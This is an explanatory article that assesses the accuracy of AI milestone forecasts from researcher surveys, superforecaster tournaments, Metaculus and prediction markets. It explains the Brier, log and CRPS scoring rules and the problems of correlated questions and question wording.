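# How well enthusiast communities, experts and markets have forecast AI milestones

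## Who forecasts AI, and how a forecast is scored

An AI forecast gives a date or a probability for an event that people can later check, such as a program reaching a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems), winning gold at a mathematics olympiad, or proving a famous conjecture. Since about 2016, several groups have made many such forecasts. AI researchers have answered questionnaires. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, have worked through sets of questions for research institutes. Traders have bought and sold contracts that pay out if an event happens. Members of the public have posted predictions on Reddit's r/singularity, on the discussion site LessWrong, and on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. The term "enthusiast community" covers everyone who follows AI closely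 by choice and forecasts it in public, including some AI researchers.

Many of the deadlines have now passed, so we can check which groups did well. The answer depends a good deal on who was in each group, what they stood to gain, and how the forecasts are scored.

### The forecasters

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reviewed earlier surveys of AI researchers and found that most had drawn their invitees from the proceedings of leading AI and computer science conferences. Where the organisers paid respondents, as Katja Grace and colleagues did in their large surveys, the payment did not depend on accuracy. Those who replied also differed somewhat from those who did not. In Grace's first survey, they had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and both traits were associated with more optimistic views on timing. The published papers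 include the wording of the questions and the spread of the answers. Most of these surveys questioned people only once, although two later teams matched some of their respondents to the first survey.

A forecaster earns the title "superforecaster" by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s, or by forecasting very accurately on the public site Good Judgment Open. Good Judgment Inc. keeps the list of superforecasters, and researchers recruit them through the company. Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, which is good evidence of skill at geopolitics. Only their results on resolved AI questions can show whether that skill carries over to AI.

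The Forecasting Research Institute has compared superforecasters with experts in two projects. One of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, by Bridget Williams's count. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI and the others in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common.

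The institute recruited the experts by writing to organisations and advertising on blogs and Twitter, then screened the volunteers. For four months, experts and superforecasters explained their probabilities and tried to persuade each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Many of the questions will not resolve for decades, so the institute could not base payment on outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it instead paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. A commenter on that announcement put the drop-out rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who finished were selected first by recruitment and then by drop-out. In a later review, *What did forecasters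 get right and wrong*, the institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed its members about once a month since June 2025. Its first three rounds included 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism and 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 14% and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results changed little.

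Experts on the panel receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasoning. Despite the lower pay, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each early survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. LEAP's organisers publish the results of each round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth round, which closed on July 7, 2026.

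Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast. Most users compete only for a place on a leaderboard, though some tournaments offer cash prizes. One of the main rankings, Baseline Accuracy, adds up a user's scores over many questions, so it depends on the number of good forecasts as well as their quality. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that a user could score well by always copying the community prediction (the aggregate of all users' forecasts, usually a weighted median), and the site hides that prediction for a period on each question partly for this reason. Metaculus is an unusually good archive because each question's page includes the resolution criteria (the written rules for settling it) and a history of the community prediction, so a reader can look up what the crowd thought on a particular day.

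Traders have a more direct incentive. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 20 cents, someone who thinks the event is 35% likely expects to gain 15 cents on each contract they buy. Such purchases push the price up, which is why people read prices as probabilities. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, Manifold uses mainly play money, and all three keep price histories. The incentive weakens over long periods because money in a ten-year contract could be earning a return elsewhere. The Alignment Forum's page *Scoring Rules* lists this as a drawback of ranking forecasters by profit.

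Traders also favour topics that interest them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reprints a breakdown of the questions in *ForecastBench* (2024), a test for AI forecasting systems. Of the 914 questions from Polymarket, 468 concern sports and 15 concern science and technology. Of the 722 from Metaculus, 172 concern science and technology. A thinly traded market on an AI question may therefore reflect the views of very few people. Polymarket has also repeatedly resolved contracts wrongly or controversially.

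Forum users are the hardest group to score. No one recruits or pays them, and their usual reward is upvotes, which readers give when a prediction is posted rather than when it comes true. Posts are dated, but users can edit or delete them. Many posts give only a year or a word such as "soon" instead of a probability, and without resolution criteria, the poster and a critic can both claim to have been right.

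### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, as Paleka and colleagues show with a borrowed example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the hundred becomes pope, but the forecast does not distinguish between the candidates. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 10%.

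Scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast against its outcome. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

averaged over all questions. Zero is perfect, and a permanent answer of 50% earns 0.25. In the papal example the uninformative forecaster scores 0.0099 and the informed one 0.0085, so the Brier score puts them in the right order.

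The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Lower is again better in this form, but Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the opposite sign, so higher is better there. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the log penalty rises to 6.9, and at 0% it is infinite. Metaculus cites this sensitivity to extreme probabilities as a reason to prefer log scores, while LEAP and Good Judgment Open use Brier scores.

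Both rules are "proper", which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as follows: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he or she really believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a person believes the chance is q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

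and the only part that the person can influence, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q. The guarantee concerns the score itself, however, and not any prize attached to it. If only the top few forecasters win money, it can pay to report something more extreme than one believes and hope to get lucky. The winner of one forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to having done roughly that.

An invented example shows how the numbers behave. Ten events are in question, and three of them happen.

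| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every event | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 30% for every event | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% for every event | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 60% for five events, including the three that happen, and 5% for the rest | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the top row, the three events that happened add (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each and the seven that did not add 0.2² = 0.04 each, for a total of 2.2 over ten questions, or 0.22 per question. The constant 30% forecast scores slightly better because it matches the frequency of the events. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) shows that, in general, the Brier score is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. For the 20% forecaster, calibration loss is (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01. The remaining 0.21 is refinement loss, which comes from failing to distinguish events that happen from those that do not. The forecaster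 in the bottom row reduces refinement loss. It accounts for much of the difference between good and mediocre forecasters, and a calibration chart alone does not show it.

A gap of 0.01 on ten questions is too little evidence to support a conclusion. Even if a 20% forecast were exactly right for each of ten independent events, three or more of them would happen about one time in three.

Brier scores are also not comparable across different sets of questions. A forecaster who knows only the true base rate b expects a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Anyone who says "no" to every question on a list of unlikely breakthroughs will therefore get low, impressive-looking scores until several breakthroughs happen.

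Some questions ask for a number, such as the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year. The usual rule for a full probability distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and the bracketed term is 1 where x is at or above the result and 0 where it is below. In effect, the rule adds up the Brier score for "will the result be x or less?" over every possible x. The score is in the units of the question, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the distance between that number and the result, as *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) notes.

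Suppose one person predicts a benchmark score of exactly 50% and another spreads the probability evenly from 40% to 60%. If the result is 70%, the first has a CRPS of 20 points and the second 16.7. If the result is exactly 50%, the first scores 0 and the second 1.7. Lower scores are better, so admitting uncertainty makes the score slightly worse when the central guess is right and improves it when the guess is far off. LEAP's panelists give only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their distribution, so its organisers use a related rule that scores each percentile separately. The rule penalises guessing too high more than guessing too low at the 25th percentile, and does the reverse at the 75th.

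### Questions that rise together

All of these averages treat each question as separate evidence, but results on AI benchmarks are seldom independent. The same few leading models are tested on all the benchmarks, and a better training method tends to raise the scores on most of them in the same year.

The same Brier scores can be strong or weak evidence that one forecaster is better than another, depending on whether the questions are related. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that AI will pass a threshold on each of ten benchmarks by a set date. The cautious one gives 20% every time, the bolder one gives 60%, and AI passes all ten. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, however the questions are related. If the questions were independent, the cautious forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, and the result favours the bolder forecaster by a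 factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the ten always rise or stall together, there was really only one event, which the cautious forecaster gave a 20% chance, and the result favours the bolder one by a factor of three.

Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. If each pair of n outcomes has correlation ρ, their average is as variable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5 that comes to 1.8 questions, and with a correlation of 0.8 to 1.2. The log score has the same weakness, since a sum of log scores corresponds to the probability of the whole set of outcomes only if the events are independent, a condition that *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) states explicitly.

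Specialists in forecast evaluation know that correlated questions are a problem. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set, partly to stop forecasters from doing well by luck. The statistical appendix of *ForecastBench* says that its tests assume independence and may overstate confidence, but that the variety of its subjects eases the problem somewhat. A set of only AI questions lacks that variety. As a partial remedy, *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests grouping related questions into blocks and weighting each block equally, so that ten related benchmark questions would together count about as much as one election question.

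Correlation between questions can also make bold forecasters look better than they are. A forecaster who answers every question on the assumption that AI progress will be fast will finish near the top or near the bottom, while one who weighs both possibilities will finish in the middle. Paleka and colleagues point out that the winner of such a contest has probably been overconfident and lucky. Among many thousands of forum users, somebody is bound to have made the winning bet, so that person's success is little evidence of how well the forum forecasts.

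### Three traps in comparing sources

Small differences in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than differences between groups of forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Even when the definition stays the same, rephrasing a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

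LEAP's panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute first reported the average answer as the probability of rapid progress, but changed the text after readers objected. The objection is sound, because a panelist who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they see no chance of rapid progress.

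The date of a forecast matters as much, because later forecasters have more information. The XPT closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while people forecasting on Metaculus in 2024 had seen ChatGPT and its successors. Metaculus also averages a user's score over time to encourage updating, so the scores on its site mix early guesses with late ones and aren't comparable with scores from a survey that people filled in once. The fair method is to score the community prediction as it stood in the week of the survey.

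Comparing a group's median with one person's forecast can also mislead. In the XPT, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Part of such a gain is arithmetic, which is easiest to show with a mean. Suppose two people say 10% and 50%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while their mean forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If the event does not happen, the individual scores average 0.13 and the mean forecast scores 0.09. The mean forecast beats the average individual score in both cases, although nobody has learned anything. A single Reddit post is therefore at a disadvantage against a Metaculus median, but the best of thousands of posts, picked after the event, has an even larger advantage over that median.

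A median also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster was. On the LEAP questions that let panelists give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if a group's median date is wrong by five years, many of its members may have given the true date a reasonable chance.

Two sources can be compared directly only if they forecast nearly the same question at nearly the same time. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT can be compared this way because they answered the same questions in the same months. A forum thread and a survey of researchers rarely match that closely, and when they don't, we can score each against what happened but can't rank one above the other.

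## AI researchers' milestone forecasts since 2016

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of their field. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the field's main venues, and 352 (21%) answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the questionnaire in full. Its 32 milestones included games, such as beating the best players of Angry Birds or winning the World Series of Poker, physical jobs, such as folding laundry, and work with language and mathematics, such as writing school essays or proving theorems fit for a top journal.

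Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each person saw only a few milestones, so each date is based on 24 to 52 answers.

To get a date, Grace's team first collected three points from each respondent, for example the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three points, which gives the probability Fᵢ(t) that respondent i puts on the task being feasible within t years. Then they averaged the curves:

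F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date for each milestone is the point where F(t), the forecast probability that AI has reached it by time t, equals 50%. By this method, 20 of the 32 milestones were forecast to occur within ten years. The forecast was 3.6 years for poker, 9.6 for school essays and 43.4 for publishable mathematics.

A simpler method is to take the median of the years people gave for a 50% chance. The two methods can give very different results. The median was 7 years for school essays, and 8.5 years for beating the best Go players after only as many practice games as a human plays, compared with a published figure of 17.6 years for the Go milestone. The people who later graded the survey used the medians.

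### Grading the 2016 forecasts

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about forecasting, graded the list in *Through a Glass Darkly* in mid-2023. He counted six milestones that the researchers had dated too early and six too late, and concluded that they had no consistent bias. AI had learned to transcribe speech, write simple Python programs, explain its moves in games and answer open-ended questions four or five years before the median forecast. The milestones for laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds and telephone banking were overdue. AI reached those for poker and school essays in the predicted year.

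The balance between early and late milestones depends on whether near misses count as late and on the method used to date the forecasts. If near misses count, Alexander's table has eight late milestones, including three that AI reached within about a year after the predicted date. The dates that Grace's team published put school essays around the start of 2026 and telephone banking in 2024, so the essays came early and the banking was not yet overdue. By those dates, at least seven milestones arrived more than a year early and only four were late, which suggests that the researchers were somewhat too cautious.

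Another analyst had graded the same 32 milestones in February 2023 and found ten of them reached, when the forecasts implied about nine. This grading supports the claim that the researchers were well calibrated:

| Chance the researchers gave | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Lengthening every forecast wait by half would have worsened the score to 0.26, and cutting every wait by a third would have worsened it to 0.29, so the overall pace was about right. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Although the researchers did not know that total in 2016, the comparison shows that they got the number of successes right without being much good at picking which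 tasks would succeed. The analyst's method made them look a little worse than they were, because it rounded every forecast between 10% and 50% down to 10%.

Four of the judgments are open to dispute, and they move the score a good deal.

The Python task allowed the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models had been trained on many sorting programs, and a researcher at AI Impacts thought this disqualified them. The analyst thought the condition applied only to what the model is given during the task. For transcription, the standard is how well a typical human transcribes speech in varied accents in a noisy place. OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers on English speech, but there was little evidence on noisy recordings. Alexander at first thought ChatGPT translated as well as a fluent amateur, but bilingual people the analyst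 asked thought they still translated better. Alexander also counted the school essay milestone as reached, while the analyst did not, because a teacher had marked two of ChatGPT's history essays below average.

The analyst had entered all four forecasts as 10%, so switching the outcome of any one of them moves the average by 0.8/32, or 0.025.

| Judgment | Reached | Researchers' Brier score | Same percentage for all 32 |
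|---|---|---|---|
| Python and transcription not reached | 8 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| As graded in February 2023 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| School essays also reached | 11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| School essays and translation also reached | 12 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The last column gives the score for someone who knew in advance only the number of successes. Whether the researchers beat that benchmark depends on four debatable calls. In the bottom row of the table, they do slightly worse than someone who forecasts 50% every time.

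The word "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to check, because nobody can observe what a lab could have done if it had tried. Angry Birds was the only 2016 forecast that fell outside the researchers' 90% range, most likely because no leading lab seriously attempted it.

### Scott Alexander's second thoughts

Alexander wrote that he would have been "in awe" of the 2016 panel if he had not seen the next one. Grace's group ran the survey again between June and August 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were the same, and the group again invited authors at the same two conferences. This time 738 people answered, a response rate of 17%. About 45 of them had also taken part in 2016.

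By mid-2023, nine milestones had been reached ahead of the 2022 survey's dates, and none had come late or on time. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. This record is partly due to timing, because the earliest date in the survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could only be early or still pending. Alexander also counts transcription and making a video from a new angle as reached in his first table but unreached in his second.

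Alexander's other evidence is harder to dismiss. The 2022 respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents' date for poker was 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, but Alexander thought it had already done so in 2021.

Perhaps respondents assumed that no one would ask about a task AI could already do, and read the question as asking about something harder. Alexander checked this against five milestones that AI had not reached when the survey closed, but that ChatGPT reached about three months later. The panel's forecasts for these were four, five, five, nine and ten years. Across the whole list, the order in which the researchers expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

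Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the problem's difficulty, whatever the current year is. An easy-sounding task gets about three years, a medium one five to ten, and a hard one about fifty. If so, predicted dates should get later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift this habit alone would produce. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the later surveys, reports a similar pattern. Of 18 tasks from the original paper, 15 had later dates in the new surveys than in 2016, and three had earlier ones.

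In 2019 another team surveyed researchers, including some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) found, however, that the forecast dates for several near-term milestones had moved earlier.

On this account, the 2016 panel did well partly by luck. Many medium-difficulty language tasks became possible six or seven years after that survey, and people forecast roughly that wait for medium-difficulty tasks in any year. This explanation is unproven, but it fits both surveys better than the idea that researchers foresaw language models in 2016 and then forgot about them by 2022. A single product, ChatGPT, also met five of the milestones, so the 32 outcomes provide far fewer than 32 independent tests of forecasting skill.

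### The same question in different words

Grace's team expected wording to affect the answers, so they tested this in the surveys by asking every timing question in two forms and randomly assigning each respondent to one. Half gave the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone. The others gave the chance that AI would reach it within set periods, such as 10 or 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion would give equivalent answers in either form.

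Survey respondents forecast earlier arrival when they named years than when they gave probabilities. In 2023, those who named years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The effect also appears in forecasts of ordinary milestones. In 2016, the median answer for when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song was ten years, but respondents asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

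The published dates give equal weight to both forms of the question because nobody knows which is more accurate. Both gradings of the 2016 survey used only the answers that named years. The other form usually produces later dates, so including it would probably have shown more milestones arriving earlier than forecast.

The gap between forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" is larger. The team asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Instead, it was 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022, and 69 years later in 2023.

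In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offer several possible reasons why forecasts were later for occupations than for tasks, without choosing between them. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said to ignore adoption.

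Framing effects can move respondents' forecasts by decades, so the forecasts probably do not come from detailed models of AI progress. Grace and her colleagues agree, and they list these effects among the signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters. Averaging noisy guesses can still be useful, but it does not remove an error that most respondents share.

### The later dates against events up to December 2026

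The October 2023 survey, held nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, went to researchers who had published at six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 people answered. Of the 32 milestones repeated from the 2022 survey, 21 had earlier predicted dates and 11 had later ones. On average, the predicted date became one year earlier. Because 14 months had passed between the surveys, the average predicted wait shrank by about two years. Grace and colleagues also added seven new tasks, several of which are now a good test of the forecasts.

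| Milestone | Survey and date for a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| School history essay that earns high marks | 2022 survey: 2025 | Reached in 2023 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2022 survey: 2027 | Reached in 2025 |
| Building a website that takes payments | 2023 survey: by 2028 | Reached |
| Doing a study and writing a paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | 2023 survey: 2042 | Unsettled |
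| Routinely finding and proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 survey: 2045 | Partly reached |
| Solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 survey: 2050 | Reached in 2026 |

The 2022 dates are the middle answers from Alexander's table, and the 2023 dates come from the averaged curves.

The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates, and even the best entrants rarely come close to full marks. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the top human score was 90. The 2022 panel's forecast was therefore off by only a year or two, while the 2016 panel had expected the milestone around 2050.

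The best evidence on the payment website is indirect. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models complete half of its tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled human work. Most of those tasks involve software, and a skilled person would need well under 27 hours to build a basic shop with a payment service.

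The longest-range forecasts missed by the most. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on September 8, 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The researchers had forecast such a result for 24 years later. They had also expected AI to produce publishable theorems before it solved a famous open problem. AI systems can now clearly prove publishable theorems, but the milestone also requires them to come up with the theorems themselves and to do so routinely, which is harder to check.

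It is less clear whether AI can produce a whole conference paper unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and a paper takes much longer. But the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it comes anywhere near that target, the survey's date of 2042 will be many years too late.

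The table can't show whether forecasts for the 2040s were too optimistic, because only a milestone's early arrival can settle such a forecast before then. Researchers were sometimes too optimistic about games and physical tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about the end of 2021, but in mid-2023 Alexander judged that it still couldn't. The 2022 survey's dates for Angry Birds (2024) and StarCraft (2025) have also passed, but labs have shown little interest in either game, and it is hard to say what they could do if they tried.

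Grace ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were "coming soon". LEAP's regular panel is the main source of more recent expert forecasts.

### Did the respondents select themselves?

After Grace presented the 2023 results from *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on an online forum, a commenter objected that only 15% of the researchers had replied. The commenter argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The commenter also rejected the defence that expert surveys usually have low response rates, saying that many get higher rates while paying people much less.

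Grace's team had tried to prevent this kind of bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The team first tested the payment on a small group and found that it raised the response rate substantially. Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Only 73% finished the 2022 survey, so drop-out may have affected the results that troubled Alexander.

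The team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so a more representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. Most of the other traits had little relation to people's forecasts.

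In Grace and colleagues' regression on their 2016 respondents, neither time in the field nor citation count had a statistically significant effect on the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence. These traits might otherwise have suggested a bias towards optimism, because respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations.

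Demographic checks can't rule out a difference in attitude between people of the same age, sex and employer. The best evidence on this point is how little most respondents had thought about the subject. Only 7.6% in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines, AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as for all respondents. This is a good answer to the forum reader's complaint, which was mainly about risk. It is weaker evidence about the milestone dates, for which AI Impacts reports no such comparison.

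Self-selection is unlikely to explain the largest misses. Enthusiasts would be expected to give dates that are too early, but the 2023 respondents put the mathematics milestones about two decades too late. The shortage of respondents from industry is a more plausible reason for late dates, since some people in industry worked at the labs building the strongest models, but the team found no sign that this shortage shifted the dates by much.

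## The record of Metaculus on AI questions

The researcher surveys recorded each person's opinion once, and people could dispute whether their milestones had been reached. Metaculus users can revise a forecast until the question closes, and the site settles each question by criteria written in advance. By early 2023, 152 of its AI questions had resolved, enough to check its accuracy properly. Metaculus published an audit that spring in defence of its record. A second audit, Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), appeared in July on the site of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had commissioned the questions the audit covers. Both audits describe forecasts made mostly before ChatGPT was released.

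### How the site combines forecasts

The community prediction is a median that favours recent forecasts. According to Metaculus, the site keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from oldest (n = 1) to newest. Forecast n then gets a weight proportional to

e^√n

The community prediction on Metaculus is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts carry about half the weight, so a dozen users responding to important news can move the prediction a long way. Because it is a median, one user with an eccentric view can't. By default, a forecast now expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it, and forecasts by bots don't count.

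Until November 2024 the site also maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good track records. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post by a Metaculus employee, explains how this worked. Each new user started with a reputation of −0.5, which rose or fell as questions resolved, depending on how the user's points compared with everyone else's. The algorithm then "extremised" the weighted result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The usual reason for this is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the median forecast tends to be too cautious.

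*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* also tested the simpler idea of using only the forecasters with the highest reputations. The test covered 1,033 yes-or-no questions on all subjects, each with at least 50 forecasters. The top five did worse than everyone else combined, and even the top 30 never clearly beat the full community. The Metaculus Prediction usually came first, though often narrowly. For questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community.

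The gap between the Metaculus Prediction and the community prediction was larger on AI questions. Few people could take advantage of the Metaculus Prediction, however, because the site hid it until a question closed and showed the community prediction in the meantime.

### The dispute over "near chance"

In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (March 2023), Grilo wrote that the community's AI forecasts performed "close to randomly". Their Brier score on the site's track-record page was 0.237, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Grilo added that the Metaculus Prediction had done considerably better on the same category of questions, with a score of 0.168.

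Metaculus replied that the figure of 0.237 covered only some of its AI questions. Its staff collected every resolved question from the site's AI categories. They found 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 "continuous" questions, which ask for a number or a date, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
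|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower is better in both columns. The baseline forecast is always 50% for yes-or-no questions and spreads the probability evenly over the permitted range for continuous questions. The community prediction beat the baseline by 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on continuous ones, and the Metaculus Prediction beat it by 27% and 40%.

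These scores are averages over the whole time each question was open. By default, the site's track-record page scores only the forecast standing at resolution, which is an easier test because the answer is often obvious by then. A reader of Grilo's post found that the community scored 0.092 across all subjects under the default setting and 0.126 when averaged over all times.

Metaculus made two further arguments against "near chance". First, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score worse than 0.207 on any question where the probability is between about 30% and 70%. Second, the staff simulated the 64 outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. These arguments show that the community may have been well calibrated, but they don't address Grilo's complaint, because a calibrated forecaster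 can still know little about individual questions.

A better test is whether the community beat someone who knew only how often such questions resolve "yes". Grilo tried this in April, in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023). The rival forecast came from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record. When a new question opened, the rule looked at the questions in the same categories that had already resolved and answered

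(1 + number resolved "yes") / (2 + number resolved)

This mechanical forecast scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. The community scored 0.210 on the full set of 64, and 0.226 based on its forecasts a tenth of the way through the time each question was open. So the community knew something about individual questions, even early on.

The Metaculus community's forecasts on AI questions were not very informative. Grilo calculated that a forecaster would get the same Brier score, 0.210, by giving 54% to every event that happened and 46% to every event that didn't. The community's score across all subjects, 0.127, corresponds to 64% and 36%. In the two smallest AI categories, the community did worse than Laplace's rule, but each had only seven questions, which is too few to conclude much.

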